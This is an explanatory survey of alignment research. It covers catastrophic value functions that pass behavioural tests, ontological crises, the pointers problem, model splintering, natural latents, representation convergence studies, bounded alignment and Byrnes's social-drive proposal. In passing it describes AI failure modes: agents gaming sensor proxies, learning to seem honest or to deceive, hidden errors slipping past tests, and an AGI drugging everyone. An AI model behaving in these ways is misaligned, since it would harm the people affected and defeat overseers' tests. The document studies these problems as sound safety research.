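In their model, people give each possible state of the world *x* a value *f*(*x*), and the agent gives it a value *g*(*x*). Training guarantees that *g* resembles *f* in some specified way. The developers then release the agent, which changes the world to suit *g*. One formula for this process is

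$$\Omega_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of each state before the agent acts, and *k* is the agent's optimising power. At *k* = 0 the agent changes nothing, and as *k* grows the agent concentrates nearly all the probability on the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call *g* catastrophic if growing power drives the expected human value down to that of the worst state, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimisation.

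They first consider a world with a finite number of states, *N*, in which the agent may be wrong about at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, catastrophic values can satisfy this guarantee whenever it allows even one error (β ≥ 1/*N*). In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains collide.

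A larger example shows why such an agent could look successful. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states. People value 100 of them at 0.9, 899 at 0.5, and the last, a disaster, at 0. The agent agrees on every state except the disaster, which it values at 1.

| Optimising power *k* | Chance of disaster | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.36 |
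| 100 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

A test of 100 randomly chosen states would miss the error nine times out of ten. A modestly powerful agent would also make the world better on average, which could persuade its developers to give it more power. The agent recognises every state correctly, so better representations or knowledge would not prevent the disaster.

The guarantee can be looser if people consider some states perfect. With *m* perfect states, and at least three different levels of human value, catastrophic values can pass only if

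$$\beta \ge \frac{m+1}{N}$$

The agent has to be wrong about every perfect state and also rank a worst state highest. If 50 of the 1,000 states were perfect, that would take 51 errors.

In a continuous world, no such margin exists. Cross and colleagues prove that for any human value function they consider, and any permitted rate and size of error above zero, some catastrophic value function satisfies the guarantee. They construct it by adding a narrow spike to the agent's values at the worst point for people. A powerful enough optimiser will reach that point however narrow the spike is.

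Their last version more closely resembles a written constitution. The agent cares about everything that people care about, and more of each thing is always better, but it may trade them off differently. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many meals as possible even if no customer is satisfied. In general, the guarantee allows an agent to lower human value, as long as that value stays at least as high as in some outcome where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Listing every value correctly is therefore not enough. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect, from experience with midtraining, that a document explaining how to weigh traits against one another works better than a bare list.

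A final value stage can appear to succeed without producing safe values. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their blackmail tests doesn't guarantee that Claude Opus 4.5 would behave well everywhere. Even 1,000 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A powerful optimiser may also seek out the situations in which its values are wrong, rather than meeting situations at random.

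The theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass tests of behaviour, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues accept that the spike is unnatural and expect that the most natural value functions would be well aligned under a strong guarantee. Current language models also may not pursue one fixed value function with ever-increasing power. The cheese experiment shows that documents about reasons can influence which of several values a model learns from the same examples, so teaching principles first might make dangerous values less likely, even if no test of behaviour could exclude them.

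Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting optimisation, for instance with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a top share of its options instead of always taking the best. In the example with 1,000 states, a quantilizer set to the top 10% would choose among 99 good states and the disaster, so the chance of disaster would be 1%. The average human value would be about 0.89, higher than at any power in the table. The method is safer but gives up some control over the outcome, and it works only while disasters are rare among the options the agent ranks highly.

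## Keeping values attached when the agent's picture of the world changes

A household robot's rule about naps refers to things in the robot's model of the world, such as a child and a state called sleep. If the robot keeps learning, it will revise that model. It may learn that sleep has several stages, or come to describe the room in terms of particles instead of people and furniture, and it may then be unclear what the rule refers to. Any layered scheme that defines values over the concepts of a lower layer has this problem. An agent could have the right values at the end of training and lose them when it learns something new.

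### Ontological crises

An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model treats as existing. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent with a utility function, which scores how good each state in its ontology is. If the agent replaces its ontology, the function may not cover the new states, and the agent can't plan until it has translated the function to the new ontology. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

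Programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, it needs another way to work out which states of the room are good.

Programmers could prevent ontological crises by fixing the agent's ontology, but the agent would then not be very capable. They could also define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent receives whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc objects that people care about what happens in the world, and that a reading is only a proxy, which the agent may manipulate. For example, a robot whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could put the thermometer in lukewarm water.

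He therefore looks for a systematic translation between models with a finite number of states. In each model, a table *T*ˣ gives the probability that action *x* leads from one state to another, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A mapping φ assigns every state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states *r* to which it corresponds:

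$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(r)$$

A good mapping should let each model stand in for the other. With a second mapping ψ from the old model to the new one, de Blanc asks that

$$\psi\, T_{\text{old}}^{x}\, \varphi \approx T_{\text{new}}^{x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{\text{old}}\,\varphi \approx A_{\text{new}}$$

The first condition lets someone predict the result of an action by translating the current state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back. The second requires both models to predict the same sensor readings. Both conditions also apply in the opposite direction, and a computer search adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

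### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of the search, with rounded probabilities. The last column applies the same mapping to another goal, standing on the second square from the left.

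| Square in the new model | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle square gets a utility of one half, only because it resembles two of the old squares about equally well. This isn't ordinary uncertainty, since an agent on the middle square knows where it is.

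Suppose the programmers chose the second square because it was beside a sick child's door, where the robot could hear her. The robot should stand beside that door, which may turn out to be next to the second or the third of the five squares. De Blanc's method can't determine which, because it deliberately uses only the structure of the two models, and neither model includes the door. Somebody would have to tell the robot what the square was for.

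Even the best mapping predicts poorly around the middle. An agent that steps right from the third of five squares always reaches the fourth. Mapping to the old model and back gives this outcome a probability of only 36%, and gives the right end 50%. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. He hoped it would lead others to work on the problem.

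### The pointers problem

De Blanc assumes that programmers wrote the utility function over an ontology they understood. Human values were not written this way, and they belong to world models that nobody can fully inspect. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values mostly concern latent variables, which a mind infers rather than observes directly. For example, people care about trees, children and whether a smile is genuine, all of which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are, so a parent wants the child to be well, not just to look well on the baby monitor.

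An AI system that tries to satisfy such values has to find out what, if anything, the person's latent variables correspond to in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. De Blanc's mapping would hide this difficulty because it has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones. If the old model had only the states "the ghost is happy" and "the ghost is unhappy", the mapping would treat a house without ghosts as a mixture of the two.

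If the system adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses a better model, some of the person's values may be undefined. For example, a medieval parent might ask a modern doctor to balance a feverish child's humours. The doctor would probably conclude that the parent wants the child to recover, and treat the infection. This is surely right, but it relies on an interpretation that the parent can't confirm without a concept of infection.

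Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People would rank a world lower if they saw mass graves in the news, but not if a genocide went unreported, so the system might infer that they prefer genocides to be hidden. If the system describes its planned actions instead, people have to predict the consequences with their own models. Someone who had never heard of genes could not usefully judge a plan for genetic engineering. Alice's mistake about the bakery was easier to correct because she lacked only a fact about a door.

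### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong recommends studying the move from one imperfect model to the next instead of looking for a perfect one. He calls it model splintering when a concept that was clear in the old model has several conflicting versions in the new one.

Suppose a robot learned to keep quiet around a sleeping child in a home where she always lay in bed with her eyes closed and breathed slowly. At least three rules fit everything the robot saw: keep quiet when a child is in bed, when her eyes are closed, or when she is breathing slowly. In another home, a child is lying in bed with her eyes closed, listening to a story and breathing normally. The first two rules require quiet, but the third does not.

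Armstrong calls each of these rules a refactoring of the original, because it uses the features of the new model and agrees with the original wherever the original applied. A rule splinters if it has no natural refactoring, or if its natural refactorings disagree about situations that can occur.

The robot could treat such disagreement as a warning and ask a person what to do. If nobody is available, it could judge each action by the version of the rule that scores it lowest. Suppose vacuuming earns 3 points, dusting earns 2, and breaking the quiet rule loses 10. Vacuuming scores 3 under the breathing rule but −7 under the other two, so a cautious robot would dust. De Blanc's averaging would give a single number that doesn't show that the versions disagreed.

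It is hard to say which refactorings are natural. "Keep quiet for closed eyes, except on the second Tuesday in May" may also fit everything the robot has seen, and if such rules counted, every concept would split into many. Armstrong requires rules that are simple to define, but simplicity depends on the features of the new model. Asking people also works only if they know the answer. They can easily say whether noise would bother a child who is listening to a story, but they may have no settled view about what happiness would mean for someone who could edit their own brain.

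### Natural abstractions

Some concepts may survive any change in an agent's model of the world. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree reveals something about others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. The natural abstraction hypothesis proposes more generally that the world breaks down into simple summaries that most minds would discover and use. If these summaries include the concepts that human values depend on, an agent could revise its ontology and still have counterparts for those concepts.

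Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be certain that its concept translates into another agent's model. They consider two agents that observe two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and use a latent variable Λ to explain how the parts are related. The result involves three conditions:

- Agreement: both agents make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each agent's latent explains everything that connects the two parts. Once Λ is given, one part carries no further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
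- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the first agent's latent. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) are both zero, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. If the first agent's latent is natural, the second agent's latent determines it, whatever else the second agent's latent contains. This is because the second agent's latent includes everything that connects the two parts, and therefore any information present in both. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if the first agent's latent is not natural, the translation fails for some model the second agent could have.

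The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any small region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant regions provide almost no further information about one another. This offers a way to resolve de Blanc's crisis. If the agent's goal refers to temperature and not to the movement of atoms, the goal can still apply after the change to quantum physics, because any theory that explains how the regions are related must determine their temperature.

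The results also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first answer. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within twice this amount, about 0.12 bits.

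The guarantee weakens quickly as the evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose a child is equally likely to be asleep or awake, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the sounds from her room in either of two separate minutes reveal which with 99% accuracy. A robot whose model fully explains how the two minutes are related has at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty left about whether she is asleep. With 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.94 bits, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

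The theorem may not cover everything people value. It works best for things that leave clear traces in many places, such as temperature or sleep, but people also care about things that leave few traces, such as pain that somebody hides or a promise to a friend who has died. Another agent might have no matching concepts for these, even if it predicted every observation as well as a person could. Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't establish that the important human concepts are natural latents.

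The translation may also be hard to find. The second agent's latent could be a full recording of the first minute of sound. The recording determines whether the child is asleep, but someone would still have to work out how to tell that from the sound. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to use natural latents directly, because a mind with limited capacity benefits from compact summaries, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem.

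The agreement condition is a problem for an agent in an ontological crisis, since agents usually adopt a new model because it makes different and better predictions. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the guarantee covers the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. That would protect the concept of temperature but not that of a balanced humour.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably, look among them for a good target, and redirect the system towards it. The theory is some way from supporting this. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents relies on too few worked examples and connects the mathematics only loosely to different kinds of concept. Examples such as a coin and a gas are also much simpler than anything a parent would want a robot to protect.

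### Evidence of convergence

Other researchers have looked for convergence in existing AI models. The platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that models trained on different data for different purposes come to share one statistical model of reality as they grow. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two reasons to expect this. Training tends to favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second reason applies especially to general agents, which must contain a world model to reach many different goals.

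However, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes some of the apparent convergence to how researchers measured it. Common measures of overall similarity give unrelated models a score above zero, and this chance score rises with the length of their embeddings. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each allow 900 comparisons, so the best score will be fairly high even if none of the layers is truly similar. Both effects make larger models look more alike.

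To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that the two models' embeddings no longer belonged to the same items, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Image and text models still matched to a significant extent in which items were closest to one another, but not in how close those items were.

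Agreement about close neighbours could help an agent extend a judgment from one case to very similar ones, as in the experiments on learning values from feedback. It may not be enough for less similar cases. Two models could agree that toddlers most resemble other toddlers but disagree about whether toddlers as a group are more like adults or dolls. The disagreement would matter if the agent had to decide whose distress counts.

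The evidence on brains is also mixed. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI models predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques and in language cortex. Researchers make such predictions by fitting a linear mapping from a model's representations to brain recordings. Gröger and colleagues caution that these fits can inflate the scores of models with large representations and fail to identify which models are like brains. A network that tracked texture might still predict a brain area that tracks shape, because texture and shape usually go together in photographs.

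In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They used recordings of six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*. Models that better captured standard features of brain activity were also more similar to EEG models of other designs. The overall structure of their representations was closer to that of language models given descriptions of the same scenes, but results for vision models were less consistent. Better EEG models did not consistently match either language or vision models more closely in which scenes they represented as most similar.

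This is almost the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found, which was that neighbours mattered and overall structure did not. Waehner and colleagues suggest that simple sensory features may determine which moments look similar in an EEG, but they did not test this. Their results are tentative because the study had only six viewers and one series, and agreement about neighbours was only modestly above chance.

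*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) recovers a shared space from brain data without using an AI model as the reference, which avoids one difficulty with such comparisons. The result bears more on whether people share representations with one another than on whether machines share them with people. These studies also compare systems at a single time. To test whether values stay attached, researchers would have to follow one agent as it revised its concepts.

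### Settling for acceptable behaviour

Ali Minai, a computer engineer at the University of Cincinnati, expects much less convergence. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) argues that general agents will differ greatly from people in their internal states and in what their surroundings allow them to do. For example, a staircase that takes a person upstairs is an obstacle to a robot on wheels. Minai concludes that people and such agents "will typically not share a common representational framework" in which they could agree on values, any more than people do with other animals.

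He also thinks that useful agents cannot be perfectly aligned. To work as a waiter or a nursing-home attendant, an agent would need autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning. These qualities would also enable it to deceive and disobey, and what it learned could gradually erase the good behaviour it started with.

Minai therefore proposes a weaker goal, bounded alignment. An agent is aligned in this sense if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He argues that people should expect no more from artificial agents than from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

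The comparison with animals doesn't fully support Minai's pessimism. A person and a dog see the world very differently, yet both know where the door is and whether there is food in the bowl. The idea of natural latents would lead us to expect both to represent such things. Much of today's AI also learns from human writing, which no animal does. But a dog has no concept of a contract or an insult, and Minai could reply that human values depend on concepts like these. In his paper, he argues from general differences between agents and doesn't measure how much they share.

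Bounded alignment lets people judge an agent without understanding its concepts, but it requires only that almost all of the agent's actions be acceptable. If a robot takes 1,000 actions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it does something unacceptable about once every ten days. That might be tolerable if the robot only breaks a cup, but the definition sets no limit on how serious the rare failures may be. A misbehaving dog can do only limited damage. Minai expects general agents to out-think people, so the standard people apply to dogs may be too low for these agents.

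The weaker goal doesn't avoid the pointers problem either. Whether people find behaviour acceptable depends partly on what they know about it. An agent that concealed a genocide could be acceptable to nearly everyone who saw its work, unless "acceptable" is defined as what people would accept if they knew everything. In that case, somebody has to work out what people would think of events they may not have the concepts to describe.

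### Steering a learned world model with social drives

If different bodies and minds lead to different values, one response is to build an agent that works more like a person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers what to do if someone discovers how the human cortex learns and builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same principles. This "brain-like AGI" would learn a world model from experience and keep revising it. Its programmers could not write that model, but they could write the reward function, which would act like innate human drives such as hunger.

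Byrnes wants to adapt two human drives, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think a friend thinks well of you. Over time, it also leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful, even when nobody is watching. He would leave out the corresponding drives towards enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

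The programmers then have to connect these drives to concepts that the AGI has learned by itself. Byrnes divides this task into three parts:

1. The AGI needs concepts of human emotions, and the programmers need to know where these are in its world model. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI learn by watching people, for instance in online videos, and then finding and labelling the concepts.
2. The AGI has to apply these concepts when it encounters people. Ordinary software for detecting faces and voices could help to direct its attention to them.
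3. When the AGI thinks that someone is happy, or approves of it, the label on that thought triggers the reward.

The values depend on the labels, which depend on the learned concepts. The AGI may be indifferent to some people if the labels cover too little, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they cover too much.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous even with perfect labels, because a powerful AGI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone down and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes approval reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting what people want. He suggests an intermediate strength of sympathy should work, since too much would overwhelm this pride and too little would have no effect. He concedes that the argument isn't airtight.

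A simple model shows how it can fail. Suppose the AGI chooses the plan that maximizes pride plus *s* times the pleasure people feel, where *s* is the strength of its sympathy.

| Plan | People's pleasure | The AGI's pride |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore people and do research | 0 | 5.5 |
| Help people live as they wish | 5 | 5 |
| Drug everyone | 100 | −10 |

The AGI helps people if *s* is between 0.1 and about 0.16. If it got 6 units of pride from research instead of 5.5, no value of *s* would make it help people, and as *s* increased it would switch directly from ignoring them to drugging them. The safe range also depends on what the AGI can do. With *s* at 0.12, it helps people in the original example. If it then invented a drug that gave 1,000 units of pleasure, it would use the drug on everyone, even though its drives had not changed.

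People may behave well partly because they fear being caught, and a sufficiently powerful AGI would have nothing to fear. Byrnes thinks that pride can survive without this fear if it grows out of one of the agent's own interests. For example, an AGI that hated being confused might come to admire clear and honest explanations and take pride in giving them. An AGI that mainly wanted a particular person's approval would be more likely to learn to seem honest.

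Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AGI of the first kind, have it study how to protect the world from dangerous AI systems, and let it discuss the options with people but not carry them out. He expects this plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse.

### Two dilemmas about updating

Byrnes describes two dilemmas he has been unable to resolve. The first, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns the immediate sense of good or bad that an AGI attaches to its thoughts. The AGI acquires these reactions from some system that labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. The programmers have to decide whether to keep updating the reactions with new labels or stop.

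Suppose an AGI looks after children in hospital and labels distress using a crying detector. If the programmers keep updating its reactions, the labels may eventually stop matching what the programmers intended. A new drug might stop children from crying without relieving their pain. The detector would register no distress, and the AGI would learn to like the drug. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when someone starts to optimise it.

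The AGI's reactions stay attached to the concepts it had when the programmers stopped updating them. The AGI might later learn that pain involves both a nerve signal and the suffering that usually follows, and start to plan with these two concepts instead of the old one. Its dislike of pain might then attach to the nerve signal, to the suffering or to neither. The old rule now has several possible versions, and without further labels, nothing would correct the AGI if it chose the wrong one.

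The second dilemma, the "value drift dilemma", is whether to fix certain values permanently. If programmers do not lock in a value such as "torture is bad", they can't predict what goals the AGI will have after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they prevent moral progress, as programmers in 1700 might have done by locking in the rule that a wife must obey her husband. The locked-in value may also prove brittle when the concepts behind it change.

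Byrnes finds each of the four options unacceptable on its own, but he now thinks programmers should mostly choose the first branch of each dilemma, continuing to update the AGI's reactions and not locking in its values. He points out that human societies already live this way. An AGI could also use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. If it only advises people, it can start work on the problem before its advice transforms the world. However, Byrnes warns that an AGI could change its ontology drastically just by thinking about philosophy.

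The appeal to foresight is only partly convincing. To protect its concern about pain, the AGI would have to know which of its later concepts should inherit that concern, and it can't know this before it has the concepts. It could refuse to adopt any model in which it was unclear how to translate its values, but then it would learn less. An AGI that protected its current values would also protect any mistakes in them, as if the programmers had locked those values in, except that the AGI would have made the decision.

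The human precedent may not extend to the most severe changes. Byrnes quotes Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, who in 2012 doubted that people who stop believing in God face a serious ontological crisis, because they still believe in themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and most of what they value concerns these. An AGI that came to describe the world only in terms of particles would have to rebuild even the concept of a person, which no known human society has done.
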